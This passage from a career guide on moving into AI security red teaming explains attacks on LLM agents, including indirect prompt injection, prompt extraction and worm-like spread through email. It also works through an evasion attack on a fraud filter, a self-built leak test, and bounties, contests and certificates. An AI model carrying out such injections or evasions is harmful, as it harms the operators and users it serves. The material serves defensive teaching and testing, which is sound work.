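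So an attacker who plants a passage also has to get the software to retrieve it, and might do this by writing the passage to resemble a question that customers often ask. The attacker may not need many documents, since Vassilev and colleagues describe a method for writing a single poisoned document that can serve several aims once it is in the collection.

A model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a command in an agreed format, such as "refund order 4471, $80". Ordinary software reads the command, calls the refund system and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent repeats this loop until it finishes the task.

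The best place to enforce a limit on refunds is the software that reads the command, because a hidden message can't make it skip a check. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest using several models with different permissions, so that the one reading strangers' emails can't issue refunds.

The loop also lets an attack spread. An injected instruction can send an agent to a web page with further instructions, or make an email assistant forward the same message to everyone in the user's address book. The second attack works much like an email worm, though it needs no malicious code.

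A learner can test this step by building an agent with one folder of documents and two harmless tools. They print everything the model receives in each round and mark the parts that an outsider could have written. Then they find the line of code that would stop a wrong refund even if the model output a call for it, or write that line if it doesn't exist.

### Step 5: the main attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. It separately covers predictive models, such as a fraud filter, and generative models, such as the LLM behind the refund agent. The table gives one example of each, with the last digits of its identifier in NIST's index (evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022).

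| Attacker's aim | Against a fraud filter | Against the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the service | Add false records until the filter is useless (data poisoning, 013) | Plant an instruction that keeps the agent busy with a pointless task (indirect prompt injection, 015) |
| Cause a wrong result | Alter a request so that the filter passes it (evasion, 022) | Plant an instruction to refund the wrong order (indirect prompt injection, 015) |
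| Obtain private information | Work out whether a person's record was in the training data (membership inference, 033) | Get the agent to reveal its operator's instructions (prompt extraction, 035) |
| Get round the owner's limits | No category | Get the agent to write something its developer trained it to refuse (prompt injection, 018) |

Supply-chain attacks have their own heading and include models that already contain a backdoor when the customer downloads them. A single technique, such as indirect prompt injection, can serve different aims, so a tester's report should state both the technique and the result.

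Some defences will be familiar from cybersecurity. The publisher of a training dataset may supply only a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content. If the publisher also provides a cryptographic hash of each file, anyone who downloads the file can detect the change. Other attacks are hard to prevent even though they require little skill. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for some combinations of model and dataset, a few fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the operators' prompts.

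Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, says one use of the index is designing courses. A red teamer should read the chapter on generative AI, which is about 20 pages, while a GRC lead can start with the index and the executive summary. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but its web page for the document still lists the March 2025 edition. NIST has found an error on one page of the index, so anyone copying an identifier into a report should check it against the main text.

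### An evasion attack by hand

Suppose the retailer has a simple filter for refund requests. The filter multiplies each of three features by its weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant of −1, called the bias. It flags the request if the total is above zero.

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Value after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value, in hundreds of dollars | 2 | 1 | 0.85 |
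| Age of the account, in years | −1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Number of earlier refunds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 |

The original score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter flags the request. A fraudster who knows the weights can lower the score by moving each feature against the sign of its weight. She reduces the order value and the number of refunds by some amount e, and increases the age of the account by the same amount. The new score is:

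2(1 − e) − (1 + e) + 0.5(1 − e) − 1 = 0.5 − 3.5e

The score reaches zero when e is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.143. Any larger change gets the request through. The last column of the table uses 0.15, which gives a score of −0.025.

This attack is impossible in practice, because nobody can have had 0.85 of a refund. If the fraudster can't change that feature, each unit of e lowers the score by only 3, and she needs e to be just over 0.167. She would have to claim a little over $83 and wait slightly more than two months. She could avoid the wait by claiming just under $75 instead. Vassilev and colleagues find the same problem with security data in general, where attacks designed for images often produce network traffic or programs that couldn't exist.

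The method also works on larger models. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and an attacker can use them to adjust the input. For this filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. In a neural network, that gradient depends on the input, but backpropagation can still calculate it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for neural networks, changes the input in a single step, and later methods take many smaller steps.

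The example also shows how small changes add up. With 1,000 features and an average weight of 1 (ignoring signs), moving each feature by 0.0005 can lower the score by 0.5. A photograph contains far more than 1,000 numbers, so an attacker may be able to change how a model classifies it without visibly altering it.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent evasion. An attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's answers, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. She can also train her own substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try that input on the target.

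The example is a poor guide to most attacks on LLMs, because a token can't change by 0.15 and someone who hides an instruction in an email doesn't need a gradient. Researchers have used gradients on open models to find strings of text that make a model comply, and some of these strings also work on closed models. But attackers often have easier options. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. The study didn't cover pages that the detector had confidently passed, so more sophisticated attacks may have gone unnoticed. Even so, the study is a good reason for Ruth to learn plain-language attacks before gradient methods.

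The test for this step is to evade the phishing classifier from step 1. The learner plots the share of phishing emails that get through against how much each email may be changed. They then repeat the experiment using only changes a real attacker could make, not ones like removing the link. The share should rise more slowly this time. Next, they can add the altered emails to the training data with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training, and check whether this has made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary emails, as it often does.

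### Choosing a course

No single course covers all five steps well. The best-known free courses teach how models work but largely leave out security, and a leading course for security staff mostly teaches how to use AI in security work.

Howard's *Practical Deep Learning* (2022), a fast.ai course, starts with working models and explains the theory later, which suits people who learn by building. The first part is from 2022, so it is a better guide to training models than to agents. A second part adds more than 30 hours of video and ends with image generation, which few security jobs need.

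In *Zero to Hero*, Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes neural networks from scratch on screen. The first lecture covers backpropagation and the second builds a simple language model, so together they match steps 1 and 2. The *Neural Networks* entry on csdiy.wiki, a guide to computing courses, puts the whole series at about 19 hours.

ARENA trains engineers for technical AI safety. According to *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* (2026), the October round was full time in London for about 30 people, but the teaching materials are public and people studying alone can join a Slack group. The course's week on evaluation is the most useful for a red teamer. Participants build a benchmark and run it with Inspect, a testing library from Britain's AI Security Institute, then build their own agents. The week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is more relevant to researchers.

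Hoelzer's SANS course SEC595, *Applied Data Science and AI/Machine Learning for Cybersecurity Professionals*, is meant to teach security staff to improve threat detection. Students build models that find phishing, malware and unusual log entries. The syllabus has no section on prompt injection or agents. The course would suit an analyst who wants to understand detection products, or someone whose employer is paying, but it wouldn't close Ruth's main gap.

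| Course | Prerequisites | Stated length | Cost | What the learner builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Deep Learning*, part 1 | A year of coding, school mathematics | 9 lessons of about 90 minutes | Free | A working model by the second lesson, later a training loop from scratch |
| Karpathy's lectures | Solid Python, introductory mathematics | About 19 hours | Free | Backpropagation, then language models up to a GPT |
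| ARENA 9.0 | Good Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability | 4–5 weeks full time, plus 8 hours' preparation | Travel, housing and meals covered; no stipend | A GPT-2 model, a benchmark, agents and a one-week project |
| SANS SEC595 | Intermediate Python | 36 hours or 6 days | Paid | Detectors for phishing, malware and network anomalies |

A GRC lead may prefer a shorter course, such as Antisyphon Training's *AI for Cybersecurity Professionals*, which lasts 16 hours and covers the history and basic methods of AI. It also includes older statistical techniques that Colin could skip if he studied alone.

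### How much each role needs

The coursework takes longer than the videos. In *Practical Deep Learning for Coders 2019*, Howard (2019) told students to allow about 10 hours of assignments for each two-hour lesson, or five hours per hour of teaching. An experienced programmer might need only two hours per hour of teaching. Most of the ranges below are based on these two ratios.

| Role | What to learn | Hours | Weeks at 6 hours a week |
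|---|---|---|---|
| GRC lead | Error rates from step 1, repeated testing from step 2, and steps 4 and 5 in outline, with no coding | 15–20 | 3–4 |
| Infrastructure engineer | Step 1 in code, steps 3 and 4 in outline, and poisoned data and models from step 5 | 20–30 | 4–5 |
| Red teamer | All five steps, with every test | 45–70 | 8–12 |
| Researcher | All five steps in depth, and training a language model from scratch | 225–320 | 38–53 |

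The GRC figure is based on the length of Antisyphon's course. The infrastructure engineer's figure allows 7 to 15 hours for Karpathy's first lecture, including practice, and about 5 hours for each of the other three steps. The red teamer needs 13 to 26 hours for the first two lectures and perhaps 10 to 15 for each later step. The researcher's total combines all of Karpathy's lectures with ARENA's programme, at 40 hours a week. The hours for the later steps are guesses, and someone who has to learn Python first will need much longer.

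An application security engineer can follow the red teamer's plan but spend more time on step 4, since the controls around an agent's tools would be a large part of the job. The total time for the red teamer's plan is close to OffSec's estimate but doesn't include the practice on live targets that lab red teams expect.

Moving from red teaming to research is a large jump because the two jobs use machine learning differently. A red teamer needs to predict how a model will react to an attack and measure whether the prediction was right, while a researcher has to change how the model works and show that the change caused the result. 80,000 Hours considers the combination of security experience and an understanding of modern machine learning most valuable in research jobs.

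The smallest plan that fits the target job is a sensible place to start. If Colin is enjoying the technical work after 20 hours, he can go back and do step 1 in code.

### Learning with an AI assistant

AI assistants are good at explaining error messages and finding bugs in training loops, which used to take people studying alone whole evenings. ARENA's optional first week teaches participants to use language models to learn faster.

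The main danger is that an assistant can write the classifier and the evasion attack in a few minutes and leave the learner with working code they don't understand. Vassilev and colleagues cite research suggesting that software engineers who rely too heavily on coding assistants may write less secure code. This is only indirect evidence about learning, since the research concerns code quality, but someone who accepts code without checking it probably isn't learning much.

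Making a prediction before running anything helps. For example, a learner could work out how large e would have to be if the bias in the refund filter changed from −1 to −1.2. The score would start at 0.3, so e would have to be 0.3 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.086. A learner who gets this wrong has something specific to ask the assistant about.

An assistant can also confidently give a wrong explanation, and beginners are the least able to notice. Small numerical examples are a good way to catch these errors. If an assistant claimed that a higher temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, the learner could try a temperature of 2 on the scores from step 2. Dividing the scores by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "Sorry" falls from 67% to 51%.

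Learners should keep their employer's code and data out of public chatbots and repeat each test without help. Otherwise, someone who has only trained a classifier with an AI assistant may reach a job interview where the employer doesn't allow AI and find that they can't do it alone.

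## Getting red-teaming experience on AI systems

Ruth's largest gap is that she has never attacked a model or an agent, and Anthropic's Safeguards team wants both experience and public work. She can start by attacking an application she builds herself, practise on public challenges and contests, report flaws to companies that pay for them, and then test an AI product in her current job. Her own application is the best place to learn red-teaming because she doesn't need permission to attack it and can log everything that happens inside it.

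### A first engagement

Ruth builds a small assistant that answers employees' questions about a folder of 12 invented documents from the furniture retailer. One document is for managers only and contains a code of 16 random characters. In the assistant's instructions, Ruth tells the model not to give the code to anyone but managers. The code has to be random so that she can tell whether the model leaked it or made up a plausible one.

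Before attacking anything, she writes a page on scope. The attacker is an ordinary employee who can ask questions and upload files. She may attack the assistant, its documents and its search software, but not anyone else's computers. She runs an open model on her own machine, after checking that its licence allows this kind of testing. She records the model's version, its temperature and the assistant's instructions, because changing any of them would make it a different experiment.

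Next, Ruth defines success. Each attempt is one message in a new conversation, and it succeeds if the employee could recover the whole code from the reply. She sets this rule in advance because she might otherwise be tempted to count near misses, such as half a code, if her results are disappointing. A program searches every reply for the code. It would miss a code that the model had spelled backwards, so Ruth also reads the replies in which the program finds nothing.

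She tries four classes of attack:

- asking for the code directly
- claiming to be a manager
- asking for the document in another form, such as a translation
- uploading a file that contains instructions for the model

She spends an evening trying variations, then picks one from each class and runs each one 50 times. She doesn't count the results from that evening, because the variation that looks best after a few tries may only have been lucky. She keeps the temperature above zero, since at zero the model would give nearly the same reply every time.

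The first three attacks never work. The uploaded file works three times.

### What three successes in 50 tries mean

The attack success rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. The true rate could be quite different, so Ruth also reports a 95% interval. The simplest textbook formula gives a range from about −1% to 13%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. In the formulas below, p is the observed rate, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

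centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here the centre is 9.1% and the margin is 7.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2% to 16%.

Even a 6% success rate is a risk because an attacker can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰). That chance would be 33% if the true success rate were 2%, and 97% if it were 16%.

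The three attacks that never worked may not be harmless either, because an attack that fails in all 50 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. Ruth also can't conclude that the uploaded file works better than asking directly. If the two were equally effective and 3 of their 100 combined tries succeeded, there would be a 12% chance that all three successes came from the uploaded file.

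The more useful result in her logs is the access flaw behind the leak. In all 50 tries with the uploaded file, the search software gave the model the managers-only document, even though the user was an ordinary employee. The model then withheld the code 47 times, so whether the code leaks on a given try depends on chance.

### Writing the report

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's AI red team describes its findings by system, actor, technique, weakness and impact. Ruth uses those headings and adds five of her own.

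| Heading | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| System | Document assistant, with the versions of the model and search software, the temperature and the full instructions |
| Actor | An employee who can ask questions and upload files |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection through an uploaded file |
| Weakness | The search software ignores the user's permissions and relies on the model to keep the secret |
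| Impact | The employee obtains a code meant for managers |
| Severity | High if the code opens a payment system, because the attack needs no special access and 20 tries would probably be enough; low if it opens a stationery cupboard |
| Repeatability | The document reached the model in 50 of 50 tries; the code leaked in 3 of 50 (6%, 95% interval 2–16%) |
| Fix | Check the user's permissions before the search software passes any document to the model |
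| Retest | Log in as each type of user and confirm that no restricted document reaches the model |
| Limits | One model, one temperature and one version of each attack |

The permission check is a stronger fix than a sterner warning in the assistant's instructions, and it is much easier to verify because it doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. Even 50 failed attempts after adding a warning wouldn't prove that the warning had worked. The check also follows the advice of Bullwinkel and colleagues to assume that a model given both private information and untrusted input may reveal the information.

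The retest should include ordinary questions too. An assistant that refuses to answer anything would keep the code safe, but nobody would use it.

### Tools for larger tests

Ruth can run 200 attempts with a short Python script. For larger tests, she can use three free tools. garak sends a model many prepared attacks and flags replies that look like failures, so it suits a first sweep. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies sets of prompts, converters that re-encode them, automated attacks that run over several messages, and scorers that evaluate the replies. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, runs a fixed set of test cases and logs the results, so it suits tests that other people will want to repeat.

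Scoring is usually the weak point. PyRIT can use a language model to score replies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say this works well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech. They found it less reliable in specialised fields, including medicine and cybersecurity, where they turned to human experts. A tester should therefore read any flagged reply and repeat the attack before reporting it.

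Employers learn more about a candidate from a new test the candidate wrote than from a scanner's output, because running a scanner is easy. PyRIT is open source and lets users add attacks and targets, so a penetration tester with decent Python skills can publish additions to it without revealing clients' secrets.

### Practice challenges and contests

The security company Gray Swan runs the best-known series of contests. Its *Proving Ground* offered new challenges every Wednesday in 2025, covering chatbots, images, agents and indirect injection, and gave each player a public profile. In October 2026, the company relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The weekly challenges may not have continued after the relaunch, so it's worth checking before planning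 around them.

Beginners can also enter contests. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an online game about manipulating AI agents with a $100,000 prize pool, is open to "anyone who can type". Gray Swan's 2025 contest *Agent Red Teaming* offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model. It also offered the ten players with the most successful attacks faster job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, the most direct route to a job among these events.

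Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) was closer to Ruth's experience. Players used AI coding agents to break into computer networks, and Gray Swan said that traditional offensive skills mattered as much as AI skills. The contest ran for six weeks, ending in December 2025, with $100,000 in cash and prizes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Penetration testers may want to look out for similar contests.

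Doing well in red-teaming contests takes persistence. NIST describes a Gray Swan contest in which just over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, an average of roughly 600 each. They found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models. Some attack was likely to work after so many attempts, so a single success is modest evidence of skill. A high rank is better evidence, though ranking by number of successes also favors people who have more time to compete.

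Contest rules may restrict what players can publish, so it makes sense to read them before making 600 attempts for a portfolio piece. If the attack itself has to stay private, players may still be able to describe how they chose their targets and what they learned from failures.

### Bug bounties

Companies that run bug bounties disagree about which AI flaws to pay for. The table compares four programmes. OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026), and *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers its older security bounty. The Anthropic and Google rows come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

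| Programme | Pays for | Doesn't pay for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks in general | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities, including access beyond a user's permissions | Safety issues, which can move to the other programme | $172,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful questions about biology | Conventional flaws, which have their own reporting route | $35,000 |
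| Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse issues in AI products | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues | $20,000 |

OpenAI might pay for a prompt injection that Google would not. A penetration tester's safest first target is probably a conventional flaw in an AI product, because she already knows how to find one and fewer companies will reject it as out of scope.

OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt injection that hijacks another user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Ruth's 6% attack would fail this test, although it would probably succeed at least once in 20 tries, so a rejected report can still describe a real risk. Even an attack that works in 26 of 50 tries may have a true success rate below 50%, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 65%. Ruth would need 32 successes in 50 for the whole interval to be above 50%.

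Anthropic's programme is harder to enter and less useful for a portfolio. Participants receive free access to a test version of the model, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Without that permission, someone could earn $35,000 for excellent work and be able to tell employers only that they took part.

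Some bounties are open only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological safety. OpenAI vetted the participants, and applications closed in June. Such bounties suit people who know biology as well as jailbreaking.

AI has also made bounties more crowded. Google stopped accepting product flaws in its open-source bounty to stem a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Arntz (2026) in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar flood, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In November, by contrast, OpenAI raised rewards and planned a security sprint with outside researchers, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI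 Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

Because so many reports arrive, a short one that an engineer can reproduce in a few minutes is more likely to get attention. Newcomers can't count on bounty income, because someone else may report the same flaw first.

### Legal and contractual limits

An account with an AI company lets someone use the product, but not necessarily attack it. The terms of service may prohibit even well-meaning, paying customers from trying to bypass safeguards. These terms also apply to someone who builds her own application on a model rented from the company. Ruth avoided them by using an open model, although open models' licences can also set limits.

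A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who research its systems in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes two versions that companies can adopt on its bounty platform. The older version covers research on conventional systems, such as websites and software, and applies by default to new programmes. The newer version covers AI research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but companies must opt in. HackerOne (2026) introduced it only in January, so a tester should look for the AI badge on the programme's page rather than assume that the older version is enough.

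Neither version changes a programme's scope, so if a company lists its chatbot but not its payment system, the promise doesn't make the payment system a permitted target. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires testers to avoid harming people and to use what they learn mainly to improve security. Demanding money to keep quiet about a flaw would violate it.

A safe harbour from one company may not bind another, which matters for agents because they often connect to other firms' services. OpenAI says anyone testing such connections must obey the other firms' terms. GitHub's bounty offers some help, since GitHub passes details of a report to an affected third party only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action against her.

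The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. Through its AI safe harbour, HackerOne is trying to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study other failures of AI systems. The department's policy covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue a tester or close their account, and testers in other countries need to check their own laws.

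*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major model developer offered outside testers comprehensive protection. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, who wrote the paper, support a safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne's scheme came later, so the finding may be out of date for some companies. A speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* said researchers also feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they tested. Someone who wants to work at a lab therefore has an extra reason to stay within its rules.

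If the rules are unclear, the safest course is to ask first and treat silence as a refusal. For their study *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models. The companies didn't answer, so the researchers didn't attack those models.

### Testing AI in a current job

For many people, the best place to get red-teaming experience is an AI product at their own company. It has real users, real permissions and engineers who can fix its flaws, and few home-made applications have all three. The tester should get written permission from the product's owner that names the systems, accounts, dates and data involved, and a person to call if a test goes wrong.

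Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a product could cause and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. At the furniture retailer, Ruth would start with a wrong refund or a leaked address, then list who could influence the agent through messages, manuals or uploaded photographs. This way, she checks whether the agent can refund a stranger's order before spending a week trying to make it swear.

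The model's abilities also affect which attacks make sense. Larger models may understand instructions in an encoding that a smaller one can't read, so testing a small model with elaborate encodings would probably waste time. Images are worth testing separately, because Microsoft's team found that one model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared on an image.

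*PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red teaming in companies has to compete with release deadlines. A tester may therefore have more success asking for two days before a release than asking for a month. The paper also describes the work spreading to policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, which gives Colin, the GRC specialist, a chance to take part. He could write the scope, find the people who know which failures would hurt customers, and track each fix until somebody retests it. That would give him practice at leading an assessment, which is his largest gap.

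### How practitioners work

Microsoft's team tests more than prompts. In one operation, it found that an AI video service used an outdated component that let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a crafted file. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A good application tester could have found this flaw without knowing how the model worked.

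Other operations needed different skills. Team members played distressed users in long conversations with a chatbot, and worked with experts in psychology and medicine on how to judge its replies. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Academic red teaming is often narrower. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. Nineteen tested only single messages, although real users and attackers can continue a conversation. Twenty treated the work as a search through possible prompts and tended to value a high success rate and wide coverage.

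These interviews are a poor guide to professional work on products. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, only three worked in industry, and the researchers excluded projects on security exploits and code generation. But the sample offers newcomers some encouragement, because it included an undergraduate and a high-school student who had each built their own collection. The researchers chose whom to approach partly by how often others had downloaded or cited their work.

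For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. They found that resistance and inertia inside organisations made red teaming less effective, and that companies often noticed risks to vulnerable users only after release. They recommend user research and testing throughout development. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so newcomers were doing much of this work. The study focused on harm to users and left out people who tested industrial systems, so its findings may not apply to a team that mainly looks for security flaws.

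A tester's instructions also affect what she finds. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to vary the type of harm and how precisely they named it. An AI attacker followed the resulting 45 sets of instructions to attack five models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. With explicit definitions of harm, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% without. On the most heavily guarded of the five models, the success rate for physical harm also fell, from 13.9% to about 5%, when the instructions named a more specific target instead of the general category.

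The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the number of attacks, 22,500, might suggest. Both features came with the original five sets of instructions, so some other difference between those sets could explain the results. The attacker and the judge were also AI models, and people may react to instructions differently. Still, the study gives testers a good reason to publish their instructions with their results. If a team was told to look for leaked passwords, the fact that it found no fraud is almost no evidence that there was none.

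### Is red teaming just for show?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater". The paper finds no agreement on what red teaming means or what a test should cover, and offers a list of questions for planning one. It accepts that companies might be using red teaming effectively where outsiders can't check.

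*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls red-teaming performative unless the organisation records the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. It also says that most teams concentrate on the model and neglect the software, people and decisions around it. The paper recommends starting before anyone builds the product, by asking whether it needs AI at all.

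Microsoft's work partly addresses this criticism. The flaw it found in the video service was outside the model, and engineers fixed it. The company also alternated between attacking and repairing its Phi-3 models. But this is Microsoft's own account, and its red team only finds problems, while product teams develop the fixes. The criticism of model-only testing is also consistent with the Carnegie Mellon review, which found that AI and cyber red teams cover different parts of an attack.

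Testing a model alone is still useful. A company choosing between two models needs to compare them under the same conditions, and a lab can't know every product its customers will build. But a good result doesn't prove that a product is safe. In Ruth's engagement, testing only the model would have shown that it usually kept the secret, but not that the search software gave the model the secret every time.

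Automated red-teaming makes the system around the model more important for people entering the field. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI has built an AI attacker, GPT-Red, which it uses to harden its models against prompt injection and considers too effective to release. Someone who only writes large numbers of attack prompts is competing with software like this.

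### What makes public work persuasive

A stranger should be able to check public work without trusting its author. For her assistant, Ruth could publish the code, the invented documents, the model version, her definition of success and the results of all 200 attempts. She should keep the three failed attacks in the report, because readers can't tell from a portfolio of successes how many attempts they took.

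Ruth should also report any results she leaves out. Feffer and colleagues lost 1,688 of their 22,500 results because models failed to respond properly, and they reported how many remained. If Ruth's assistant crashed in five attempts, leaving those out without saying so could make her success rate look better or worse than it was.

Publishing every attack in full can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues shortened their examples of harmful output and kept the full collection for researchers and affected developers who ask for it. Ruth's attack on her own invented documents carries little risk, but if the same attack works on a commercial product, she should report it to the company and agree with them on what she may publish. An employer who reads a careless disclosure may wonder whether she would keep its secrets.

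Removing a client's name may not keep the client anonymous if other details identify the product, so a candidate should ask for written permission or rebuild the flaw in an invented application. She should also say what she did herself, particularly if she worked in a team or used an AI assistant to write the code.

One complete investigation is probably more convincing than 20 screenshots of jailbreaks, because an employer can follow the decisions behind it. The write-up should open by explaining what an attacker could do and how to stop it, in a paragraph that a product manager could understand, and leave the intervals and logs for later. Ruth's work on the home-made assistant takes her only to level 1 of the skills audit, since it is still an exercise. To reach level 2, she needs to attack a realistic system, and a contest on commercial models, an accepted bounty report or an authorised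 test at work would each count.

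## Certificates: what they test, cost and prove

None of the sixteen job adverts required a security certificate, yet at least seven certificates in AI security have gone on sale since August 2025. Their exams have little in common. OffSec's candidates spend 24 hours breaking into a simulated company, while CompTIA's answer up to 60 questions in an hour. Some certificates with "AI" in the title are about using AI to do conventional security work, so the exam is a better guide to what a certificate covers than its name.

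### Exams in attacking AI

OffSec's *AI-300* course has 50 to 100 hours of material and leads to a certificate called OSAI+. In the exam, candidates have 24 hours to attack a network of ten machines and another 24 hours to send in a report.

AI targets account for 75 of the exam's 100 points, which is exactly the pass mark. The exam has six machines in two chains of three, a separate AI machine, a domain controller (the server that manages a network's accounts) and two decoys with no flaws. OffSec gives 15 points for each AI machine, 10 for each conventional one and 5 for the domain controller. The six chained machines must therefore be worth 80 points, which is only possible if four are AI targets and two are conventional. A penetration tester who avoided the AI targets could score at most 25. Candidates also have to attack both chains, because even a chain of three AI machines, plus the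 separate machine and the domain controller, would bring only 65 points.

Hack The Box announced its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) in *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). The 12 training modules, which Hack The Box developed with Google, cover adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and privacy as well as LLMs. Candidates have seven days to assess a simulated company. They must also write a report of commercial quality, according to *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*.

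EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* describes a "hands-on" certificate with a six-hour, 70-question exam. *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional*, a course page from the training company Phoenix TS, lists 65 of those questions as multiple-choice and only five as practical. If all questions carried equal marks, a candidate could fail every practical task and still score 93%, which would be enough to pass because EC-Council's pass mark varies by exam version but is never above 85%. The practical tasks may carry extra marks, however, and the tasks themselves could be substantial, since a candidate who spent 90 seconds on each multiple-choice question would have more than 50 minutes for each one. It's worth asking EC-Council how the marks are divided before paying.

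GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS, has an upcoming AI Penetration Tester certificate (GAIPT). Until 9 February 2027, GIAC is selling it only with SANS's *SEC536* course, which takes 18 hours and includes 15 labs on subjects such as prompt injection, stealing model weights and attacking agents. The course suits web testers because students need to know web security but not AI or Python. SANS also promises to teach the measured success rate of each jailbreak technique, which should help Ruth with her second-largest gap.

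The training site TryHackMe has an easier exam, AI1. In *AI1 Exam Guide*, BigFawn expects the exam's 13 exercises to take 6 to 8 hours, although candidates have 48. Someone with a security background needs 40 to 60 hours to prepare. Nobody supervises the exam, so an employer can't be sure who took it.

### Exams for engineers and managers

GIAC's AI Platform Security certificate (GAIPS) covers how to defend LLM applications and the pipelines that build them. It is the closest match for an application or cloud security engineer. The linked course, SANS's *SEC545*, lasts five days and ends with a contest to find and fix flaws in AI infrastructure.

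CompTIA's *SecAI+* is broader. Securing AI systems accounts for 40% of the 60-question exam, using AI in security work for 24%, governance for 19% and basic concepts for 17%.

ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for managers. Governance makes up 31% of the exam, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, and risk and controls make up the rest. Candidates must hold an active CISM or CISSP, both established security certificates. A GRC specialist like Colin who has neither would have to earn one first. ISACA also offers the AAIA, which focuses on auditing.

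Other options include ISACA's AAIR and the Cloud Security Alliance's TAISE. InfosecTrain's *Ultimate Guide to AI Cybersecurity Certifications in 2026* lists both alongside the company's own training programme. ISC2 launched an AI security certificate in July 2025, according to GLACIS.

SANS says its AI courses lead to six GIAC certificates, but several of these test AI for security:

- The Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) uses AI to attack conventional targets, for example with deepfakes and phishing emails.
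- The AI Security Automation Engineer (GASAE) automates security work.
- The Machine Learning Engineer (GMLE), which SANS (2023) announced before the current wave, applies machine learning in a SOC.

Ruth could easily buy the wrong one, since "Offensive AI Analyst" sounds like someone who attacks AI.

### Prices and terms

| Certificate | Audience | Prerequisites | Content | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
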